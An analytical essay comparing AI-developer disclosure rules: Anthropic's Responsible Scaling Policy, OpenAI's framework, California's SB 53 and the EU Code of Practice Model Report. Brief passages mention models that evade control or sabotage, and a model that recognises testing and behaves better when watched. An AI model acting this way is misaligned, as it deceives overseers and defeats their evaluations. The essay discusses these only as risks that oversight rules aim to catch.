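Whether a model is "more capable" depends on which models it is compared with, and Anthropic has changed the comparison. Version 3.0 used the models in the latest Risk Report. A revision in May 2026 widened this to all models whose relevant risks Anthropic had already analysed in public, including in system cards. Suppose a January report covers model A. In March, Anthropic launches model B, which is far more capable, and analyses it in its system card. Model C follows in May and is slightly better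 than B. Under the February wording of version 3.0, C needs its own discussion because it is far more capable than A, but under the May wording it doesn't. The change avoids repetition, but a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them being "significant". The next scheduled report would then be the first to assess their combined effect.

A modest update could go about seven months without being covered in a Risk Report. Since version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. An update launched the day after that date can be left out, and the next report may appear six months after the first. Until then, the update has at most a system card.

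Anthropic also stages disclosure by recipient. The full report goes to its board, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) and to at least 200 employees. The public gets a version in which Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research) and the redactions are so extensive that an outsider could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers receive a nearly complete text within a week of the board receiving the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The trust can also request a review at other times. In February, Anthropic's models did not yet require outside review, although the company was running pilots.

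The third document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to develop a method of attacking Anthropic's own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its progress openly. By April it had reported achieving two of the goals.

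Anthropic's two triggers for an extra analysis depend on the model itself, unlike OpenAI's list. Neither trigger would clearly apply if Anthropic opened an existing model to fine-tuning or weakened a safeguard. Anthropic would normally report the weakened safeguard in its next Risk Report. OpenAI's rule for assessments handles such changes better, though OpenAI does not promise to publish what it finds.

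### What Anthropic gave up

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now sets out what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and separately what it believes the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if others do not.

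Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both conditions are hard for one company to establish, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information.

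Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for rewriting its policy. First, the capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

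The blogger thezvi is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the fundamental design principle of the new text. Anthropic answers such complaints by saying that it always meant the policy to be a living document. In April it added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

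The critics are right about the central change, because version 3.0 allows Anthropic to pause but doesn't commit it to pausing. Outsiders could previously point to a rule that bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did, although Anthropic could rewrite that rule. As a disclosure policy, however, version 3.0 is an improvement. It requires Anthropic to report regularly on all its public models together and to explain decisions that a launch document might omit. Because crossing a threshold now has fewer fixed consequences, it matters more whether outsiders get the information in time to object.

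OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2025. ailabwatch's post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearer and better organised than the old one, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how much assurance its safeguards had to provide.

### Numbers and judgement

The current triggers depend on words such as "significant", "major", "material" and "unexpectedly". Such words adapt well to new developments. OpenAI's framework can cover a product that nobody had thought of in 2023, whereas a fourfold rule would have missed many of the gains from reasoning models. But the company decides what the words mean, usually under pressure to launch. If it decides that a change was too small to count, it need not publish that decision, so outsiders may never learn of it and be able to dispute it.

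A numerical threshold can still require judgement, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. In February 2026, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. By April, Anthropic had to clarify that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it revised the threshold again to specify that it would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research while overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic admits that the idea has been difficult to put into practice. The threshold also helps determine when outside review becomes compulsory, so this uncertainty directly affects disclosure.

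Dates have worked better than multiples of compute for deciding when a report is due. Anyone can check whether six months have passed since the last Risk Report, without access to a training cluster or an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's experience with the three-month rule is a fair reason to worry about rushed testing, but that rule required a full new round of tests. A company is less likely to rush its tests if the deadline only requires it to publish what it already knows, including which tests are unfinished.

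A fixed schedule alone would still leave a dangerous new model unreported for months, so it has to be combined with a trigger based on capability. That trigger is easier to check if every new model is compared with the same earlier one. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded that model's capabilities, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. Deciding what "clearly" means still takes judgement, but because the baseline stays the same, a series of small improvements will eventually require a report. Inexpensive automated tests on every update, including distilled models, would also solve the circularity in OpenAI's fourth category. Of the three companies, Anthropic comes closest to this combination, although its May revision moved away from a fixed comparison.

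OpenAI has since returned to the idea of numerical thresholds. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), it proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for models, and proposed combining it with other tests. Perplexity would reflect better training methods as well as more compute, so it avoids some of the guesswork in effective compute. But a new tool or a weaker safeguard can make a product riskier without changing the model's perplexity. OpenAI accepts that such scores do not guarantee that people can control a model, and its first proposed requirement is evidence that developers can monitor what the system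 does.

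## California's transparency report under SB 53

California turned part of this voluntary practice into law with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must now publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The White House and Seoul commitments had no such deadline. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain how it decides which versions qualify.

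### From a veto to the signed text

SB 53 followed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and he asked three experts to advise the state on regulating frontier AI.

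Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Under this approach, developers should disclose what they know about their models, because they know them best, and others should be able to check what they disclose. The group drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies that had concealed their own research. ExxonMobil's researchers, for example, modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

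The working group wanted more openness about how developers obtain training data, manage risks, protect model weights and test models before deployment, and about how people use the models afterwards. It wanted the public to know how long outside evaluators had access to a model and whether the developer paid them or restricted what they could disclose. It also warned that transparency is often not enough to hold companies accountable unless someone verifies what they publish.

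About three weeks later, on 7 July 2025, Anthropic made a narrower proposal in its post *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, which called for a law requiring only the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card for each model. The post mentioned possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The accompanying draft rules, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would require the system card at deployment and give companies 30 days to correct a violation.

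By then SB 53 was already before the legislature. AGORA dates the bill to 7 January 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener amended it on 8 July, the day after Anthropic's post. His office said the bill drew on the working group's recommendations. The July text has a lot in common with Anthropic's proposal, but the dates alone cannot show whether either influenced the other.

The legislature amended the bill three more times, on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, according to FastDemocracy. Two committee analyses, both titled *SB 53* (2025), show how the reporting duty shrank. The first, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is dated 16 July and describes Wiener's July version. The second is dated 11 September and describes a text very close to the one Newsom signed.

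| | Version of 8 July 2025 | Signed law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report on risks | Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Only those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Which models | All of that developer's foundation models | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| The developer's own assessments | Results, and the steps taken in response | Summaries |
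| Outside assessments | Results, length and extent of access, independence, limits on what testers could disclose | The extent to which outside evaluators took part |
| Deploying a model despite a catastrophic risk | The reasons, the decision process and the limits of the tests | Nothing specific |
| Risks from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

The committee had strengthened the bill in July, adding annual outside audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. By September, the bill no longer required audits, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these changes to opponents' concerns. However, the definition of catastrophic risk became broader, with the threshold falling from more than 100 deaths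 or serious injuries to more than 50 in the signed law.

The cuts to information about outside testing probably matter most. A developer can now describe "the extent" of outside involvement in one sentence, without revealing how long the testers had or whether the developer had to approve their conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues considered these details crucial for judging a test.

SB 53 also departs from the working group's advice by using a revenue threshold. The group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this passage in opposing the bill. They overstated their case by describing SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, since smaller developers must still publish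 a basic report, though that report does not have to address risk.

### What the report contains

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the duty in section 22757.12(c). Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven items on its website:

- the address of that website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
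- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue must add summaries of four more:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
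- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model

The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, published after the signing, lists the two sets of items together, as if every frontier developer had to publish both. The first seven items are much less demanding than the rest. They would fit on a product page, and a small company could publish them without testing the model at all.

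The law counts the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $450 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would therefore stay in the lower tier until January 2028, even if it released one of the world's most capable models before then.

For large developers, the content of the four summaries depends on the framework because the legislature prescribed no tests. A company that promises few assessments therefore has few results to report. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident in which a model helps with certain weapons, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The White House commitments of 2023 also called for reports on societal risks such as bias, which SB 53 leaves out.

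Letting developers put all of this in a system card was a sensible concession, because the main companies already published such cards and a separate report would have repeated much of their content. Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state to keep costs down by asking for information that companies already produce and avoiding duplicate reporting. The card still has to contain every required item, though brief coverage might be enough. Even a 200-page card would technically fall short if it omitted the supported languages.

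### Which day counts

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The law sets no minimum number of users and makes no exception for products a company calls experimental.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to a testing institute on 1 February, to twenty paying companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The report is due on 1 March. The institute's access does not count, because its "primary purpose" is evaluation. Without this exclusion, a developer would have to publish its test results before outsiders could run the tests.

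The words "primary purpose" leave some room for interpretation. Early customers often use a model for real work and also send the developer feedback on it. A company that wanted to postpone its report could call this an evaluation, and the law lists no criteria for distinguishing a tester from a customer. Payment, the number of users and the kind of work they do would all be reasonable evidence. A company that charges for access and lets customers use the model in their own products would have a weak case.

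The three disputes of 2025 would have been different under this rule. If Google used more than 10^26 operations to train Gemini 2.5 Pro, its report would have been due on launch day rather than three weeks later. OpenAI could not have excused GPT-4.1 by calling it "not a frontier model", since SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, not by its rank among competitors. Deep research would still be a hard case, because the need for a report would depend on whether it was a substantially modified version of an existing model or only new software around one.

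A developer can meet the deadline by publishing the report at the same time as it releases the model, and it does not have to send the state a copy.

### Redactions and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Nobody approves the redactions in advance, but that copy would be useful evidence in a later investigation.

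The trade groups argued that companies should not have to disclose or justify withholding confidential information. Because the law requires developers to publish only "summaries", large developers already get much of this in practice. A developer must acknowledge and explain a redaction, but it can leave the same fact out of a short summary without readers seeing a gap. A developer that found one alarming result among thirty tests might be tempted to report only the overall conclusion.

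SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A summary that hid an alarming result could well count as misleading, but someone would first have to learn that the result existed.

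An employee is the most likely source of information about what a published summary omits. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their employer to the state's attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but the legislature removed them. Outside testers, who may know just as well what was omitted, therefore don't have this protection.

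A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no fine under this law for failing to publish the seven basic items.

For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. The law does not specify whether each day of delay or each missing summary is a separate violation. A company in a close race could rationally decide to pay a single fine to save a few weeks. The business groups nevertheless called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The signed law has no correction period, which makes the deadline much stronger.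 Under the 30-day period Anthropic proposed, a company could have published its model card 22 days late, as Google did, without being fined.

### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

Much of the law's effect depends on what counts as a substantial modification, because developers update their models so often. Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The legislature let companies set the definition but required them to write it down in advance.

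The July version of the bill required slightly more, as developers had to explain when a change was large enough for them "to conduct additional assessments" as well as to publish a report. The final text kept only the part about reports. This is a loss because the omission risks the same circularity as OpenAI's rule for updates with unexpected gains.

There are good reasons to avoid a fixed legal definition, since the companies' own compute multiples had become outdated and companies know sooner than legislators which kinds of change matter. Still, reasonable definitions can give very different results. In July 2025, Anthropic's draft rules required a new system card after "the addition of a substantial and new capability to an existing model", while its post called for an update whenever a model was "substantially revised". If further training made a model far better at finding software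 flaws, which it could already do, the second test would probably require a new card, but the first arguably would not, because the capability was not new.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had tests of their own in the voluntary policies they published in 2025. Both policies, like Anthropic's proposal, predate the signing of SB 53, so they illustrate the range of possible answers and are not the companies' legal definitions. Applied to four common changes, they would give roughly these results:

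| Change to an existing model | Anthropic's draft rules: a substantial new capability | Google DeepMind: meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | OpenAI: a significant change in deployment conditions, or unexpectedly significant gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much better at something it could already do | Arguably not | Yes | If the gain was unexpected |
| Customers can fine-tune it | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if earlier reports no longer apply |
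| It can now browse the web and act for hours | Yes | Yes | Yes, if earlier reports no longer apply |
| The developer weakens a safeguard | No | No | Plausibly |

Two companies could therefore make the same change, and only one would have to publish a report. A reader comparing their websites might conclude that the reporting company's product was more dangerous, even though the only difference was that company's stricter definition.

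The law also gives large developers a financial incentive to write vague frameworks, because they can be fined for not following their own. If a developer promises a new report whenever a score on a particular cyber test rises by five points, the attorney general can easily prove a breach, but a promise to report changes that it "considers significant" leaves little to prove. xAI's "may utilize" would also be difficult to violate. Public criticism, however, gives developers a reason to be more specific.

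Anthropic has separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go further. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The law's penalty for developers that break their own frameworks would presumably apply only to this document. The required summaries also cover only assessments made under the compliance framework, so Anthropic could omit any made solely under the voluntary policy. Its system cards have usually contained much more than the law requires, but the extra information remains voluntary.

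A company's definition also may not be final, because the law requires a report on any "substantially modified version" and does not make the developer's own test conclusive. The attorney general could argue that a change was substantial in the ordinary sense even though the company's framework excluded it. Smaller frontier developers must report on substantially modified models but do not have to publish a framework, so they have only the ordinary sense to go by.

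Companies can also change their definitions. A large developer must review its framework every year, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. On a literal reading, it could narrow its definition, release an update without a report the next day, and publish the new definition four weeks later. A court might not accept this, but the legislature could have prevented it by making new definitions take effect only once they are published.

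A better arrangement would combine the companies' definitions with a short legal minimum. For instance, the law could require a new report whenever a model reaches a higher risk tier in the developer's own framework, or the developer releases the model's weights or removes a safeguard that its last report relied on. Companies could add to this list as they learned more. These events are fairly easy to identify, and together they would cover the most worrying changes in the table.

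### Adding up compute

The compute counted toward the threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers or actions) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

Suppose a company trains a model with 8.2 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 5 × 10^24 each month on reinforcement learning. After three months the total is 9.7 × 10^25, still below the threshold. The fourth update brings it to 1.02 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. On the most natural reading of the law, the company must then publish a report when it deploys that version, even though the fourth update may have changed the model no more than the third did. After that, the total no longer matters, and the fifth update needs a report only if it is a substantial modification.

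Without this cumulative rule, a developer could start with a model just below the threshold and improve it indefinitely without having to publish a report. The rule also suits reasoning models, whose developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning after the initial training. But it makes a model's total compute harder for outsiders to estimate, since companies rarely publish the compute used for each update. A distilled model might also have many of a larger model's abilities after training with a fraction of the operations. The law does not mention distillation or specify whether any of the larger model's compute counts towards the distilled model's total.

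The business groups worried about the opposite problem, in which one company modifies another's model. They asked the legislature to state that the original developer is not responsible for versions that unaffiliated parties have substantially changed. The legislature did not add such a clause, but companies that modify models benefit from the definition of a frontier developer, which covers only someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that downloads a very large open model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations would therefore apparently not become a frontier developer.

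Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated, so the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules, the views of companies and researchers, and how simple a definition is to apply. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

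An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the law's scope by regulation. Under the signed law, the department only advises, and the legislature must approve any new threshold. Political control over a law's scope is reasonable, but it is slow when an efficient new method can make a threshold outdated within months. The annual review also omits the terms "deploy" and "substantially modified", which need it at least as much. Nobody has to collect the companies' definitions of these terms, compare them or recommend a common one.

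### The first year

Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance framework before the law took effect. The company argued that mandatory disclosure would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew, which was also why it had supported the bill. The law's clearest benefit is probably that a company whose models and revenue exceed the thresholds can no longer stop publishing system cards when it loses interest in them.

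Other parts of the law have taken longer to settle. In July, National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) was still advising companies to analyse whether the law applied to them and to begin building the internal governance it requires. Four months later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's guide to implementing the law, treated some basic matters as open choices for California, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

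Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step and say its purpose is to produce evidence. Because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, they think the state should make companies reveal what they know and use that information to write better laws. They want California to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models, obtain enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. These priorities are sensible, but the guide is not fully independent. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report that inspired SB 53. Another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 working group and joined Anthropic after finishing his part of the guide.

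Two other assessments are more critical. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten governance principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", while the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. This is a fair description of the safety frameworks, in which companies set out their plans, but it is too harsh on the transparency reports, in which large developers must also summarise the results of assessments they have carried out.

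Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues, by contrast, write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. On the transparency report, the law's text supports the critics more. The attorney general can sue over a false or missing report, but the law does not direct any agency to read the reports, repeat a test or inspect the records behind a summary. The planned audits would have been the main routine check.

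From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual figures on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Neither has to state how many transparency reports developers published, how many were late, or how often a company decided that an update was too small to need one.

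## The EU Code of Practice and its Model Report

California's transparency report is a public summary that no agency has to read. In the European Union, developers give a much more detailed report to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and publish at most a summarised version. They have to explain why they consider the model safe enough to release, what would undermine that conclusion, and how they plan to develop the model over the next six months.

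Under the AI Act, the law underlying the Code, developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and mitigate its "systemic risks". The Commission explains that these are risks specific to the most advanced models that could cause widespread harm in the EU, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The extra duties apply to models that exceed 10^25 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). This is a tenth of the American threshold, so a cluster that needs 116 days to reach 10^26 operations would pass the European threshold in less than 12.

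The Act states these duties in general terms. On 10 July 2025, the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which turns them into steps, many with deadlines. Its safety and security chapter sets out the steps for models with systemic risk, and it also has chapters on transparency and copyright. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the Code's working groups.

### What signing means

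Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that xAI (called "X" in the article) signed only the safety and security chapter.

A signatory promises to follow the Code and can point to this when the AI Office asks how it complies with the Act. In return, the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company could file every report on time and still breach the Act if its safeguards were inadequate. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, is therefore too generous in describing the benefit as a "presumption of compliance".

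Meta has the same duties under the Act as other providers. It must show by other means that it meets them, and UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has announced stricter checks for companies in this position. But the deadlines below come from the Code, so Meta must keep assessing its most advanced models but does not have to send the AI Office a report in this form every six months.

New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing the rules a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

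### One launch on the calendar

Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on Monday 6 September 2027 that it is developing a model with systemic risk, and plans to release it in the EU on Monday 25 October. Ignoring public holidays, the steps would fall on these dates:

| Step | Deadline | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the Commission under Article 52 | When the developer knows it is developing such a model | 6 September |
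| Confirm the safety framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release | 4 October |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Within five business days of confirming it | 11 October at the latest |
| Run lighter tests | At trigger points the developer has chosen | Throughout |
| Complete the full risk assessment | Before release | Before 25 October |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 25 October |
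| Give the AI Office an updated report | Within five business days of confirming the update | Depends on the update |
| Refresh the report, if the model is still among the developer's most capable | At least every six months | 25 April 2028 |

A developer has "confirmed" its framework once it has obtained the approvals that its own procedures require. Both deadlines for this step apply, so the developer must meet the earlier one. If the company brought its release forward to 11 October, it would have to confirm the framework by 27 September, a week earlier than in the table.

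The framework must define risk tiers and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The developer can use an existing framework for several models but must reassess it at least every 12 months.

In the framework, developers also have to list and justify the trigger points for lighter tests, which can be automated. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, tools or inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it answers). A developer could still use a fourfold increase in training compute, as Anthropic did in 2023, but it could also test whenever it gives a model a new tool. If the results are worrying, the developer has to examine the model more broadly or carry out a full assessment.

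In a full assessment, the developer identifies and analyses the systemic risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The Code treats 20 business days as suitable for most tests, so a company releasing its model on 25 October would normally begin testing by 27 September. The company also needs independent outside evaluators unless the model qualifies for an exemption or an early search finds no suitable ones. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the company had to find evaluators this way before testing, it would need to open the call by 30 August, a week before it notified the Commission.

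The Code's term for release is "placing on the market". Separate Commission guidelines, which EUbusiness summarises, explain this term and define who counts as a model's provider. The duties fall on the provider, so that definition matters when one company modifies another's model.

### The 15-day delay

A developer can release a model and deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report without delay. In the example above, the full report could arrive as late as 15 November.

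The interim report must contain the developer's complete reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and describe any way the model materially changes the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). Examples of such changes include a new method of improving models cheaply, or written reasoning that people find harder to follow. The developer can submit the test results, safeguard description and any reports from outside evaluators later.

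For three weeks, the AI Office may have the developer's conclusion without most of the evidence for it. This is a drawback, since a popular model can reach millions of people in that time. The Code allows only the document to be late. The developer must still finish the full risk assessment before release, so it cannot use the extra days to complete its tests. An update can also arrive 15 business days late, or up to 20 business days after the developer confirms it.

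Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it on 16 April. If the Code's deadline had applied to that card, Google would have missed it by one day, even with the maximum delay of fifteen business days, which would have ended on 15 April. Google would also have had to explain on launch day why it considered the model's risks acceptable, which it did not do publicly.

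### Inside the Model Report

The most important part of the report gives the reasons for proceeding. The developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether governments or outside evaluators influenced that decision.

The developer then has to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might concede that its model could help with serious cyberattacks but argue that a filter blocks nearly all such requests and that the developer checks the identity of its heaviest users. This argument would fail if attackers found a reliable way around the filter, or if the developer published the weights and lost control over who used the model. Writing these conditions down before release makes it harder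 for the developer to claim afterwards that a bypassed filter was never very important.

A developer could weaken this requirement by listing only vague conditions, such as "a significant change in the threat environment". Companies could be similarly vague under California's rules, where they define "substantially modified" for themselves. But in the EU, a regulator receives the conditions together with the argument they are part of, and can ask for better ones.

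The developer must report all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored each test, and compare the scores with human performance where possible. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection prevents a company from showing only its model's best behaviour. The report must also compare the risks with and without safeguards, so that the AI Office can see how much the safeguards reduce them.

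The rules on outside testing include much of what the California legislature cut from SB 53. The developer must describe the access and resources that evaluators had, or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. It must also include any available reports they have written, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If no outsider tested the model, the developer must show that one of the two exceptions applied.

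Other parts describe the model's abilities, intended behaviour and security, and how the developer has used it, including to build or check other models. One report can cover several models if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others. Google publishes one detailed report per model family, which might fit this rule, but the developer must still explain how versions differ in risks and safeguards. This requirement partly answers Bankston's complaint about fine-tuned versions.

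In the six-month outlook, a developer must describe in general terms the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. It must also say how future versions may differ in what they can do and how they tend to behave, and what new safeguards it plans. This overlaps with the advance notice that Belfield recommends, though the outlook does not have to include a start date or the expected compute for the developer's next training run.

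In an October outlook, a developer might report that it plans to spend the winter training its model to work unsupervised for several days. The AI Office could then prepare suitable questions and look for testers before the new version arrived. The Code treats such plans as subject to change, so a developer that abandoned this project would not have broken a commitment. This is sensible, because a binding forecast would encourage companies to write as little as possible. However, the outlook is then only useful if the AI Office compares it with later reports and asks about unexpected differences.

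### When a change calls for an update

Measure 7.6 contains the Code's equivalent of a "substantial modification". A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come true
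- the model's capabilities, tendencies or opportunities to act have changed materially, such as through further training, more tools or more inference compute
- people use the model, or build it into other products, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because better test methods now exist

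The second example covers changes that a rule based only on training compute would miss. A developer that lets a model think for an hour instead of a minute may greatly improve its results on hard problems without further training. A model that could only write about software flaws may be able to exploit them once it can run programs. Opening a model to fine-tuning would also qualify if it materially changed what users could do with it.

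Weakened safeguards are harder to place on the list, but the general test covers them. If the company in the earlier example switched off its filter, it would remove one of the main reasons it had given for accepting the risk.

The other four grounds on the list can arise even if the developer changes nothing. For example, if researchers discover that a model recognises when it is being tested and behaves better as a result, its safety results become less reliable and its report may need an update. California's law has no similar rule for transparency reports.

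The deadline depends on what prompts the update. After a discovery or an incident, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time". If the developer deliberately makes a change that it will release, it must complete the full assessment and the updated report before release. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

The AI Office may nevertheless learn about the change after users do. A developer could confirm its updated report on a Monday, release the new version on Tuesday and give the AI Office the report the following Monday. For the first release of a model, by contrast, the report is due by the day of release unless the developer uses the 15-day delay. A gap of several days is tolerable for a modest update but hard to justify for a major one, such as giving a model control of users' computers. Since the developer has to finish the report before release, it could send it the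 same day with almost no extra work.

Developers still decide whether a change is "material". The Code improves on OpenAI's rule for updates with unexpected gains by adding lighter tests at trigger points, which can reveal such gains. But this only works if developers choose their trigger points well. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase in training compute but not after adding tools could miss the kind of change that Measure 7.6 describes.

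### The six-month refresh

Even without a material change, a developer must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this refresh in three cases:

1. The model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act have not changed since the last report.
2. The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
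3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

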